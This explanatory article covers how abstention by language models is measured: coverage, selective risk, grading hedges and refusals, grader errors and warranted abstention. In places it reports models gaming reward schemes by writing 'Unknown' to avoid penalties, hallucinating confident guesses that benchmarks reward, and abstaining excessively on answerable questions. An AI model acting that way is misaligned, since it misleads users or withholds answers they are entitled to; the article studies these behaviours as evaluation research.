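# Measuring abstention quality and the accuracy-coverage tradeoff

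## Why accuracy misleads when a model may decline to answer

Researchers and developers test language models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They usually report accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions. If the model answers every question, accuracy also gives the share of wrong answers, since the rest must be wrong. But a model can also abstain, which means giving no answer. It may write "I don't know" or refuse, and some systems withhold an output that their own checks mark as doubtful. Each response is then correct, wrong or an abstention, and accuracy counts the last two the same way.

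A wrong answer is worse for the person asking than no answer. Someone who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere, but a confident wrong answer often gives them no reason to.

### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models take the same 100-question test. Model A answers every question and gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 38 right and 10 wrong, and declines to answer the other 52. A ranking by accuracy puts A first, 40% to 38%, even though A gives 50 more wrong answers than B and only two more correct ones.

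Coverage and selective risk show the difference between A and B. Coverage is the share of all questions that the model answers, which is 100% for A and 48% for B. Selective risk is the share of answered questions that the model gets wrong, which is 60% for A and 20.8% (10/48) for B. It estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong when the system doesn't abstain, which *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes as the risk of a "silent" failure. A doctor who passes on an automated diagnosis to a patient would want to know this risk. Selective risk is easy to confuse with the overall wrong rate, which divides wrong answers by all questions. B's ten errors are 10% of all the questions but 20.8% of the questions it answered.

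A small identity connects these figures:

accuracy = coverage × (1 − selective risk)

B's accuracy is 0.48 × 0.792 = 0.38. Because accuracy is a product, very different models can have the same accuracy. A model with 38% accuracy on 100 questions may have answered all of them and got 62 wrong, or answered only 38 and got every one right.

### Confidence scores, thresholds and operating points

Coverage is often something that the operator of a system can choose. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, describe a system that may decline as a pair of functions. The first, f, produces an answer for an input x. The second, g, decides whether to release it:

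g(x) = 1 (answer) if κ(x) ≥ θ, and 0 (abstain) otherwise

Here κ(x) is the confidence score for an answer, and the system abstains when the score is below the threshold θ. Coverage is the average of g over all inputs, and selective risk is the error rate on inputs where g equals 1. The score only has to rank answers that are more likely to be right above those that are less likely to be, so it does not have to be a true probability.

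Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the ranking is at all informative, selective risk too. Each setting gives one pair of coverage and selective risk, called an operating point. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. It was wrong on about 6.5% of images when it had to label all of them. With one threshold it labelled 96.0% of the test images and erred on 4.9% of those. With a stricter one it labelled 78.6% and erred on 0.9%. The network was the same throughout, but its accuracy, with abstentions counted as not correct, fell from about 93.5% at full coverage to 77.8% at the stricter threshold. Judged by that number alone, the classifier would seem to have got much worse.

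A chatbot that writes "I don't know" on its own usually has no threshold an outsider can see or adjust. It still answers some share of the questions and gets some share of those wrong, so its normal behaviour is also an operating point.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1957, C. K. Chow showed that a machine reading printed characters should reject a character when the probability of its likeliest reading falls below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is relative to a rejection. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, characterised a recognition system's performance by its tradeoff between errors and rejections. Chow counted errors as a share of all cases, including rejected ones, so that error rate is an overall wrong rate in today's terms. The terms "risk" and "coverage" became established later, and El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named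 the "risk-coverage trade-off" in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

### The case of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini

Two real models closely resemble Models A and B. Both were tested on SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, each with a single answer, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) used it to compare two small OpenAI models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini (listed there as gpt-5-thinking-mini). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, later tested the same two models again. The last two columns of the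 table below are calculated from the published shares.

| Run | Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% | 76% |
| 2025 | GPT-5-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 48% | 54% |
| 2026 | o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 97.4% | 78.9% |
| 2026 | GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 36.8% | 56.5% |

In the first run, o4-mini is two points more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. In the second run, its accuracy lead grows to 4.6 points, and the gap in wrong answers is even larger. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy also doesn't reliably indicate how much it knows, because it was more accurate than o4-mini when the prompt told both models that only correct answers would earn credit.

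Neither model did well, and even GPT-5-mini was wrong on more than half of the questions it chose to answer. This is partly because SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one of four responses from OpenAI models got wrong, and because the models had no web access in the 2025 run. The results are therefore much better suited to comparing the two models than to estimating how often either one errs in daily use. GPT-5-mini's abstention rate also rose from 52% to 63% between the runs, so a model's operating point can shift with the details of the set-up.

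The label "hallucination rate" can also mislead, because testers use it for different fractions. Hallucination is the common term for a plausible falsehood from a language model. The GPT-5 system card, in which OpenAI reported its tests of the model, applies the label to the 26% and 75%, which are both overall wrong rates.

The first SimpleQA results already showed this pattern. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini got 8.6% of the questions right and 90.5% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku got 5.1% right and 19.6% wrong and did not attempt the rest. GPT-4o-mini therefore ranks higher on accuracy, despite giving far more wrong answers.

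### Why guessing never lowers accuracy

These results are no accident of one benchmark. Take any test that gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for everything else, and let p be the probability that the model's best guess is right. Then:

expected score from guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score from abstaining = 0, and p is never less than 0

So a guess is never worse than an abstention, and it is better whenever it has any chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version. If the test-taker has a finite list of plausible answers and believes that the grader will accept at least one of them, then abstaining is never the best response, whatever else the test-taker believes. This is because at least one answer on the list must have a probability above zero.

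A guess can have a tiny chance of being right. In OpenAI's example of guessing a stranger's birthday, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance, while "I don't know" is certain to score zero. Guessing helps much more on multiple-choice tests. If model B's 52 declined questions had four options each, random guessing would turn about 13 of them into correct answers. With no added knowledge, B's accuracy would rise from 38% to 51%, well above model A's, and its wrong answers would rise from 10 to 49.

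*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of the Nature paper, compares a model that correctly signals its uncertainty and never states a falsehood with an otherwise identical model that guesses whenever it is unsure. The guessing model scores higher when answers are graded only as right or wrong.

The proof assumes that wrong answers and abstentions earn the same score, so it fails once wrong answers lose enough points. It also shows that an incentive exists, but not how strongly it affects real models. Kalai and colleagues argue that the effect is strong, because developers effectively optimise for benchmark scores when they select training data, algorithms and models. This is plausible, but their paper does not measure the effect. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it scored below its predecessor on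 SimpleQA accuracy, and presented the increase in abstention as an improvement.

### How many benchmarks give credit for "I don't know"

The incentive matters more when this kind of grading is common. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined four leaderboards (public rankings of models) and the ten evaluations behind them. Two of the leaderboards combine existing tests: the Capabilities ranking from HELM, an evaluation project at Stanford, and the Open LLM Leaderboard. The other two rank models on a single test each, SWE-bench for software repairs and Humanity's Last Exam for expert-level academic questions. Nine of the ten evaluations give "I don't know" no credit, the same score as a mistake. These nine mark multiple-choice answers, compare a final answer with a reference, check whether a response followed its instructions, or run a program against tests.

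The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10, but even there abstaining earns little credit. "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, the score for a reply that does not help the user in a meaningful way. A "fair" reply that contains factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model that makes something up can still outscore one that admits ignorance.

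Ten evaluations from four hand-picked leaderboards are a small sample, and some tests do credit abstention. HELM's larger collection includes BBQ, a test of social bias in which the right answer to many questions is that nobody can tell. But the claim is about which tests get attention, so the most prominent leaderboards are a reasonable place to look. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, later found the same pattern in four older, widely used benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K), none of which rewards a model for declining.

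The problem extends to agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) note that the grader for AgentBench's database tasks compares only the final state of a table with the expected one. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number therefore scores the same as one that checked first. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, extra steps spent on checking can push an agent over the step limit, so that it earns no credit. They also cite an observation by Kapoor and colleagues that, under current grading, a web agent that exposes someone's credit card details gets the same score of zero as one that declines to act.

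### The opposite failure

Ranking models by selective risk alone is also misleading, because a model can score well by declining almost every question. A model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 has a selective risk of 0%, so it would rank above model B, which answered 38 questions correctly. Its accuracy of 1% does reveal the problem. Selective risk is undefined for a model that answers nothing, since the formula would divide by zero.

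Researchers on selective classification have long dealt with this by fixing one quantity and optimising the other. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both forms of the problem, in which the designer either caps selective risk and maximises coverage, or sets a minimum coverage and minimises selective risk. Without these limits, a system could trivially maximise coverage by answering everything, or minimise selective risk by answering only the surest case.

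Excessive abstention is also a practical concern. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, some of which had no valid option. ChatGPT Astra was right on 54.0% of the questions it answered, against 26.1% to 37.9% for the other seven. A ranking by selective risk would therefore put it far ahead, even though it abstained on 63.0% of the questions that did have a valid option. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and two Gemini models were nearly tied, with 29.1%, 30.3% and 30.6% of their answers correct, but ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on only 1.1% of the questions, far less often than the Gemini models. These figures are medians of three trials, so small differences between models may well be noise, but the gaps in abstention are large.

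Coverage and selective risk therefore have to be reported together, and even then they do not always show which model is better. Model A has higher coverage and model B has lower selective risk, so the choice depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user. A gives 2 more correct answers than B and 50 more wrong ones. If an abstention does no harm, A is the better choice only when a wrong answer does less than one twenty-fifth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

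## Sorting free-text responses into right, wrong and declined

Accuracy, coverage and selective risk are all calculated from the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Graders have to get these counts from free text, and models often write something less clear-cut than "1912" or "I don't know". For example, a model may write that the year was probably 1912 but that the user should check. Whether that counts as a correct answer or an abstention depends on the grading rules, which differ between benchmarks.

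### Required tokens and phrase matching

Grading is easier when the form of an abstention is fixed in advance. The evaluator prompts the model to write a set token such as IDK when it doesn't know, and a script searches for that token. If the model follows the format, the script can detect abstentions with almost no errors. Agents can abstain in a similar way. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a test of office work in which an agent can call a special tool to abandon a task it finds impossible and give a reason.

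A script that looks for set wording misses abstentions phrased differently, and looser rules for rescuing badly formatted answers can mistake an abstention for an answer. For multiple-choice questions, Artificial Analysis asks the model to end with a line such as "Answer: A" and searches for that pattern. If the search fails, the script tries a series of fallback patterns, the last of which accepts a capital letter followed by a space or punctuation mark. That pattern would pick out the "I" in "I don't know", so on a test with options A to J, the abstention would count as a choice of option I.

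A required token also alters what the test measures, because it reminds the model that abstaining is possible, which ordinary users seldom do.

Phrase matching lets the model answer in any form and searches the response for expressions such as "I don't know". The SimpleQA grading instructions, by Wei and colleagues, include more than a dozen graded example responses to a question about the names of Barack Obama's children. A script that treats "don't know", "not sure" and "cannot answer" as signs of abstention would misclassify three of them. It would count as an abstention a response that names both daughters and adds "I'm not sure", which should be graded correct. It would do the same with a response that admits not knowing the names but states that Obama has three children, which should be graded wrong. It would also miss an abstention that asks for more context about which Obama the user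 means. The script would still agree with the proper grade on more than three-quarters of these deliberately awkward examples, so its agreement on ordinary responses should be higher. A longer list of phrases would catch the request for context but not fix the other two errors, because those responses do contain the phrases.

### Language models as graders

Many benchmarks now use a second language model to sort responses. This grader receives the question, the reference answer, the response and a set of instructions, and returns a grade. It can recognise an abstention in any wording, but it also makes mistakes, and few benchmarks measure them thoroughly.

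Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA responses, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the grader on only two. In another check, they had a person answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers as incorrect, but the researchers read those 56 and found that 15 were right. These mistakes amount to 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the "incorrect" verdicts. The two results are compatible because the person was right about 95% of the time, so there were few "incorrect" verdicts and even a small number of grading mistakes made up a large share of them. As language models become more accurate, grading mistakes will likewise make up a growing share of their measured errors.

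Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, test models on 20 datasets that include questions without a definite answer. Their grader is a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which only has to decide whether a response is an abstention. It agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of responses from two larger models. If its errors were equally common in both directions, then:

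measured abstention rate = 0.12 + 0.76 × true abstention rate

A model that abstains on 10% of questions would appear to abstain on 19.6%, and one that abstains on 90% would appear to abstain on 80.4%. The grader would therefore shrink the difference in abstention rate between any two models by about a quarter. Real error rates probably differ between abstentions and answers, and the 88% figure alone doesn't show which is higher.

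The AbstentionBench instructions, reprinted in *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), also give the grader the question's label, which marks whether abstention is the right response. The grader arguably shouldn't have the label, since it doesn't need it to recognise an abstention. Having the label may make it more likely to count an ambiguous response to an unanswerable question as an abstention. This would make the tested models look better at abstaining than they are, though the size of the effect is unknown.

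Other measured agreement rates fall in a similar range. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) reports that a language-model grader judged correctness accurately for 92% of short answers and 94% of long ones. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) grades responses of about 200 words on people, works and organisations. Its first filter decides whether a response is an abstention, describes the wrong thing or needs a closer check, and agreed with human judgement 79.19% of the time. The later check of individual facts agreed with it 87.74% of the time. These rates come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the graders, but they suggest that a few per cent of error is normal and that 10% or more is not unusual.

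Graders sometimes fail to return a usable grade. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) counts the tested model's response as not attempted when this happens. This is convenient but unwise, because every grader failure then looks as if the tested model declined to answer.

### Hard cases under three sets of rules

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual knowledge, grades responses as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The partial grade is for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail. The table below applies the published rules of SimpleQA, AA-Omniscience and AbstentionBench to invented responses to the question "In what year did the Titanic sink?" The AbstentionBench column shows only whether each response counts as an abstention.

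| Response | SimpleQA | AA-Omniscience | AbstentionBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably 1912." | Correct | Correct | Unclear |
| "Probably 1913." | Wrong | Wrong | Unclear |
| "1912, but I'm not sure, so please check." | Correct | Probably correct | Probably an abstention |
| "I don't know, but it could have been 1911 or 1912." | Wrong | Abstention | Probably an abstention |
| "Some time in the 1910s." | Abstention | Partial or wrong | Unclear |
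| "That's a false premise. The Titanic never sank." | Wrong | Wrong | Abstention |
| "Which ship called Titanic do you mean?" | Abstention | Abstention | Abstention |
| An empty response | Abstention | Abstention | Unclear |
| "The Titanic sank in" (cut off) | Abstention | Probably an abstention | Unclear |

The unclear entries arise because Kirichenko and colleagues define abstention broadly, as refraining from a direct answer, and their examples include communicating uncertainty or caveats. "Probably 1912" is a direct answer that also communicates uncertainty, so it could count as either an answer or an abstention.

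The grading rules differ most on the list of candidates. SimpleQA counts it as wrong, because one of the two years contradicts the reference. AA-Omniscience counts it as an abstention, because the response includes an admission of ignorance, and the instructions contain a very similar example about the origin of a thought experiment in philosophy. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) counts any guess as an attempt and any answer that "covers" the correct one as correct, so the list could also be graded correct. The same sentence could therefore receive full credit, no credit or a penalty, depending on the benchmark.

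Partial answers are hard to grade even within a single benchmark. In a SimpleQA example where the reference names two daughters, answering just "Malia" is wrong, but naming Malia and admitting uncertainty about the other daughter is an abstention. Answering "more than 50k" when the reference is 120k is also an abstention. Under the AA-Omniscience instructions, 100.2 million is correct for a reference of 100 million, but 28.1 million is partial for a reference of 28 million. An answer of "1.5" is wrong for software version 1.5.0, because version numbers must match exactly.

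SimpleQA scores from different papers are comparable only if the graders used the same instructions. *Cortex* (2026) uses SimpleQA questions with shorter grading instructions, under which an incomplete answer is wrong and a response counts as an abstention only if it is too vague to make a factual claim. The response that names one daughter and admits doubt about the other could therefore change from an abstention to an error.

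Whether a response that rejects a question's premise is right depends on the question. Every SimpleQA question has a valid answer, so rejecting the premise is a mistake. AbstentionBench deliberately includes questions with false premises, which the model should correct. Establishing which questions have false premises is a separate problem from recognising a correction in the response.

Empty and truncated outputs often have technical causes, such as a failed connection or a limit on response length. If they count as abstentions, an unreliable connection lowers the number of answers marked wrong. Artificial Analysis has a much better approach than grading the blanks. It retries failed requests up to 30 times, reviews the remaining failures by hand and withholds results that persistent failures have distorted.

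Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so the evaluator must also choose which text to grade. Kirichenko and colleagues found that such models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and then gave a definite final answer. The final answer is the right text to grade, because the user is meant to act on it.

### A hedge as an answer, an abstention or a probability

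One reason to count a hedged response as an answer is that the user can act on it. If the date is wrong, "Probably 1913" will mislead someone who needs it, though less than "1913" would. Counting hedges as abstentions would also let a model avoid ever being marked wrong by adding "but I'm not certain" to everything it wrote. The model would get no credit for its correct answers, but it would score perfectly on any measure based only on errors.

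The objection is that the rule discards useful information. A model that marks its doubtful answers is more helpful than one that states everything with the same confidence, but the SimpleQA rules give both the same score if their answers match.

The third option is to treat the hedge as a rough probability and keep it separate from the grade. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* takes this approach, with a grader that ignores expressions of doubt when it judges whether an answer is right. An evaluator can then use the hedge as a confidence score and set a threshold on it. Because "probably" has no fixed numerical value, researchers often ask the model for a number instead, but Wei and colleagues found that the models they tested consistently overstated their confidence.

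Graders still need to identify abstentions when a benchmark asks models for their confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, each response should include an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Under the official instructions, which Artificial Analysis reproduces, the grader marks a response without a final answer as not correct and records a missing confidence as 100%. A plain "I don't know" is therefore recorded as a wrong answer given with complete certainty.

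Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that models can exploit the same gap during training. They reward a model both for being right and for stating an accurate confidence c. In one scheme, a correct answer earns 1 − 2(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −2c². A model that has probability p of being right and honestly states c = p can expect:

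p × [1 − 2(1 − p)²] + (1 − p) × (−2p²) = p(2p − 1)

This is negative whenever p is below one half. Writing "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 earns exactly 0, because the grader counts it as a wrong answer whose low confidence was accurate. The model therefore does better by writing "Unknown" whenever it is less than 50% sure. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on questions about supplied documents, some of which they had removed. On the hardest questions, its accuracy was 21.0% when the reward depended only on correctness and 9.6% under this scheme, a relative fall of 54%. On the easiest questions, the relative fall was 16%, from 62.7% to 53.0%. If the factor 2 is replaced by 1, the expected reward becomes p², which is never negative. With that change, accuracy stayed close to its levels under the correctness-only reward.

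Tan and colleagues leave open how a model should respond when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. The model could state "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess and give a confidence near 0%. "Not enough information" is a claim about the question that can be true or false, whereas "I don't know" is a claim about the model. If a grader puts both in one category, the results don't show whether the model recognised a flaw in the question or lacked the knowledge to answer it. Benchmarks that include such questions should therefore grade "unanswerable" separately.

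For short factual questions, it is probably best to grade a hedged response as an answer and record the hedge alongside the grade. This keeps wrong answers visible, and anyone who prefers another rule can recalculate the scores.

### Refusals on safety grounds

A model may decline a question it could have answered, because its developer considers the subject dangerous. SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have no separate grade for this and count every refusal as not attempted, whatever its cause. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these cases when choosing their questions, and leave refusals over policy, safety or copyright to other research.

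Mixing safety refusals with abstentions out of ignorance can make a model look more aware of its limits than it is. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 30 out of ignorance. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not correct, so this model's rate is 50% (30/60). If a safety filter then blocks a random 20 of the questions, the model gets 32 right and 24 wrong, with 44 abstentions, and its hallucination rate falls to 35% (24/68), even though its knowledge and judgement haven't changed. Its selective risk is still 43%, but its accuracy has fallen by eight points.

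This became a practical problem with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt for questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI model engineering. Flagged prompts never reached Fable 5. In Anthropic's own apps, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered them instead. Developers using the API got a refusal and could choose to send the prompt to Opus 4.8.

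Vals AI, an independent testing company, tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered its overall score across the company's tests only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so the effect was concentrated in a few subjects.

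Together, the two GPQA figures set limits on how reliable Fable 5's own answers were, though neither measures it. If both scores come from the same responses, Opus 4.8 supplied correct answers to 37.6% of the questions, so the classifiers blocked at least that many. They can't have blocked more than 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered 55.56% correctly. Fable 5 was therefore right on at least 89% (55.56/62.38) of the questions it answered. A reader who didn't know about the refusals would take a score of 55.56% as a sign of mediocre scientific knowledge.

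The right score depends on its purpose. A developer choosing a product needs the score with the fallback if the product will use one, and otherwise the score that counts refusals as failures. A researcher who wants to know what Fable 5 itself can do needs to compare its results on the questions it answered with other models' results on the same questions. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports this comparison as well as combined results. On the tasks that Fable 5 handled alone, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8.

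A grader can't always separate these cases from the text of a response alone. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, recorded the switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry, so a grader that saw only the answer would have credited that answer to Fable 5. Artificial Analysis labels its current Claude Fable 5.2 entries "Default Fallback", so readers at least know that another model may have contributed.

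### How far grading errors move the rates

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 500 plain answers, of which 300 are right and 200 are wrong. It also gives 300 hedged answers, of which 100 are right and 200 are wrong, and abstains on the remaining 200 questions. The first row below counts hedged answers as answers. In the next two rows, the grader mistakes 5% of the hedged answers, 15 in all, for abstentions. In the last row, the grader follows a rule that counts all hedged answers as abstentions. The net score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong answers, divided by the total number of questions.

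| Grading | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Selective risk | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 400 | 400 | 200 | 40.0% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 0.0% |
| 5% error, spread evenly | 395 | 390 | 215 | 39.5% | 49.7% | 64.5% | +0.5% |
| 5% error, all on wrong answers | 400 | 385 | 215 | 40.0% | 49.0% | 64.2% | +1.5% |
| All hedges count as abstentions | 300 | 200 | 500 | 30.0% | 40.0% | 28.6% | +10.0% |

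A 5% error has little effect on a single score. It matters more when comparing models, because a model that never hedges gains nothing from it, and a one-point lead could come entirely from the grader. The choice of rule has a far larger effect, cutting this model's hallucination rate by more than half for the same responses.

Repeating the test won't expose either effect. Jackson and colleagues found that scores barely changed when they repeated their test ten times with a sample of models, which suggests that random variation is small. But a grader that misreads hedges will misread them on every run. To find such errors, people have to grade a sample that includes enough hedged and partial answers to measure the error rate on those separately.

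### Replacing the grader

Jackson and colleagues first graded AA-Omniscience with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders better than the three alternatives they tried. After that model was deprecated, Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in the first half of 2026. On August 6, the company announced a third grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which it chose for its strong agreement with human judgement (Artificial Analysis, 2026). GPT-5.6 Luna also took over grading Humanity's Last Exam and a test of reasoning over long documents.

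Artificial Analysis describes the effect as small. Most models moved by less than a point, and the largest increase was 2.7 points, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. But these are changes in the company's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and the same update revised a banking test and its grader, so they don't show the effect on AA-Omniscience alone. AA-Omniscience accuracy then made up 8% of the index, and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) made up 4%. A new grader could have lowered a model's hallucination rate by ten points and raised its index score by only 0.4. The notice is therefore good evidence that the overall ranking was stable, but it provides almost none about hallucination rates.

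Artificial Analysis applied the update to all its published results, so models on the leaderboard remained comparable with one another. Scores that others had quoted before August could no longer be compared with them. In October, Artificial Analysis also replaced the 6,000 questions with a revised set of 3,000 and warned that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

AA-Omniscience also relies on a single grader, which now comes from a company whose own models take the test. For its office-work test, Artificial Analysis uses three judges from different developers to reduce bias towards any one family of models. Such bias is less likely on factual questions with a reference answer, but it can still affect how hedged and partial answers are graded. An evaluator can check for it by having the old and new graders mark the same stored responses and publishing, for each developer's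 models, how many responses moved between each pair of grades.

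## Deciding which abstentions were warranted

Grading shows how often a model abstained, but not whether it should have. GPT-5-mini declined about half of the SimpleQA questions in the 2025 run. All of these questions have answers, so a strict evaluator could count the abstentions as failures. But most of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong, so most of those it withheld would probably have been wrong too. A more lenient evaluator could therefore count most of the abstentions as successes.

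Researchers use three definitions of a warranted abstention, meaning one that was the right choice. The question-based definition counts an abstention as warranted if the question has no settled answer or the prompt lacks the information needed to find it. The counterfactual definition counts it as warranted if the model would have answered incorrectly. The expected-value definition counts it as warranted if the model's chance of being right was below a threshold set by the penalty for an error. That threshold is 50% if a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains.

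### Ten abstentions under each definition

Suppose a model abstains on all ten invented questions below. The second column gives the chance that its best answer would have been right, and the third shows how it did when the evaluator made it answer. The last three columns show whether the abstention was warranted under each definition, using 50% as the required chance of being right.

| Question | Chance of being right | Forced answer | By question | By counterfactual | By expected value |
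|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | 98% | Right | No | No | No |
| Year a well-known novel appeared | 70% | Wrong | No | Yes | No |
| Birthplace of a minor painter | 40% | Right | No | No | Yes |
| Winner of a small engineering prize | 40% | Wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Population of a village in 1911 | 5% | Wrong | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four-option question, pure guess | 25% | Right | No | No | Yes |
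| Fact missing from the supplied document but familiar from training | 90% | Right | Yes | No | No |
| Next roll of a fair die | 17% | Right | Yes | No | Yes |
| Year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize (she won two) | 0% | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Drug dose by weight for a dog of unstated weight | 5% | Wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the model's ten abstentions, 40% are warranted under the question definition, 50% under the counterfactual definition and 70% under the expected-value definition. All three definitions agree on only three abstentions. The last two columns differ on both the novel and the painter because of luck. In one case the model had good reason to answer but would have been wrong, and in the other it had good reason to abstain but would have been right.

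### Labels that belong to the question

AbstentionBench applies the by-question definition on a large scale. Kirichenko and colleagues shortlisted 82 existing datasets and kept those in which abstention was the right response to at least some questions. They also built new datasets from popular mathematics and science tests. The benchmark has more than 35,000 questions, each labeled for whether a model should abstain. The warranted abstentions fall into six groups: nobody knows the answer, the question has a false premise, the answer may have changed since the model's training, the answer depends on personal viewpoint, the context lacks a key detail, or the user's intention is unclear.

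Many of the labels come from deleting information. Kirichenko and colleagues kept each original mathematics and science problem and added a copy without the text that precedes the final question. They removed everything about the patient from MediQ, a medical dataset. For questions about current affairs, they compared the reference answers from October and December 2024 and marked a question as one to decline if its answer had changed. A model trained in 2026 may have been trained on the December answer, so evaluators have to update these labels for newer models.

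Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models abstained almost perfectly on one set of unknowable questions, but almost never on the MediQ questions without patient details. Size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well. Training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, and they abstained less even in mathematics, a focus of such training. A system prompt that described when to abstain helped models with and without reasoning training.

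Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same tradeoff. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines 7,500 answerable questions with 7,500 from AbstentionBench that call for a refusal. Without extended reasoning, Gemini 3.6 Flash declined 91.9% of the questions it should have declined, and GPT-5.4 Mini declined 59.5%. Switching on reasoning for four models raised the share of answerable questions that each got right by 7 to 18 percentage points, but lowered the share of warranted refusals that each made by 9 to 24 points.

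By-question labels are reliable only if the questions marked unanswerable really have no answer. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a dataset of web searches because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without the missing context, and another dataset because its questions had several acceptable answers rather than none. Some errors of this kind probably remain among the 35,000 questions and carry over to UtilityBench.

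A deeper limitation is that the label does not depend on what the model knows. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies which internal components of a model affect whether it answers or abstains. It labels these choices purely by whether the question is answerable, so any abstention on an answerable question is a "false abstention". This suits the paper's aim of finding out how models handle signs that a question has no answer. But it gives the same label to a model that abstains because it cannot work out the answer and one that knows the answer and withholds it.

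Multiple-choice tests can reduce this problem by pairing questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* presents each of its 194 questions twice, once with the valid option and once with a wrong option in its place. A model that has no knowledge of Arctic science and always abstains would get full marks when the valid option is missing and none when it is present. The difference between a model's abstention rates in the two versions is therefore better evidence of whether it detected the missing answer than either rate alone.

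### Asking again and requiring an answer

The counterfactual definition depends on an answer that the model didn't give, so the evaluator has to ask the question again. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) first allow the model to decline questions, then repeat only the declined ones with an instruction always to answer. They found that most models rarely refuse the second time, and they count any remaining refusals as wrong answers.

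*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same procedure with PopQA, a test with many questions about obscure subjects. When the prompt only told GPT-5 mini to write "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the model abstained on 71% of the questions. The published rates imply that it got about 36% of those questions right when forced to answer, so about 64% of its abstentions were warranted by counterfactual. The researchers' own prompt asks for a confidence level, states the payoffs for answering and abstaining, and adds principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. With this prompt, the model abstained on 44% of the questions, and about 80% of those abstentions were warranted.

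An earlier approach compares a model with its previous version. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, trained Llama 2 models to admit ignorance and defined two scores for the change. The prudence score covers questions that neither version got right:

prudence = questions the new version declines ÷ questions that neither version answers correctly

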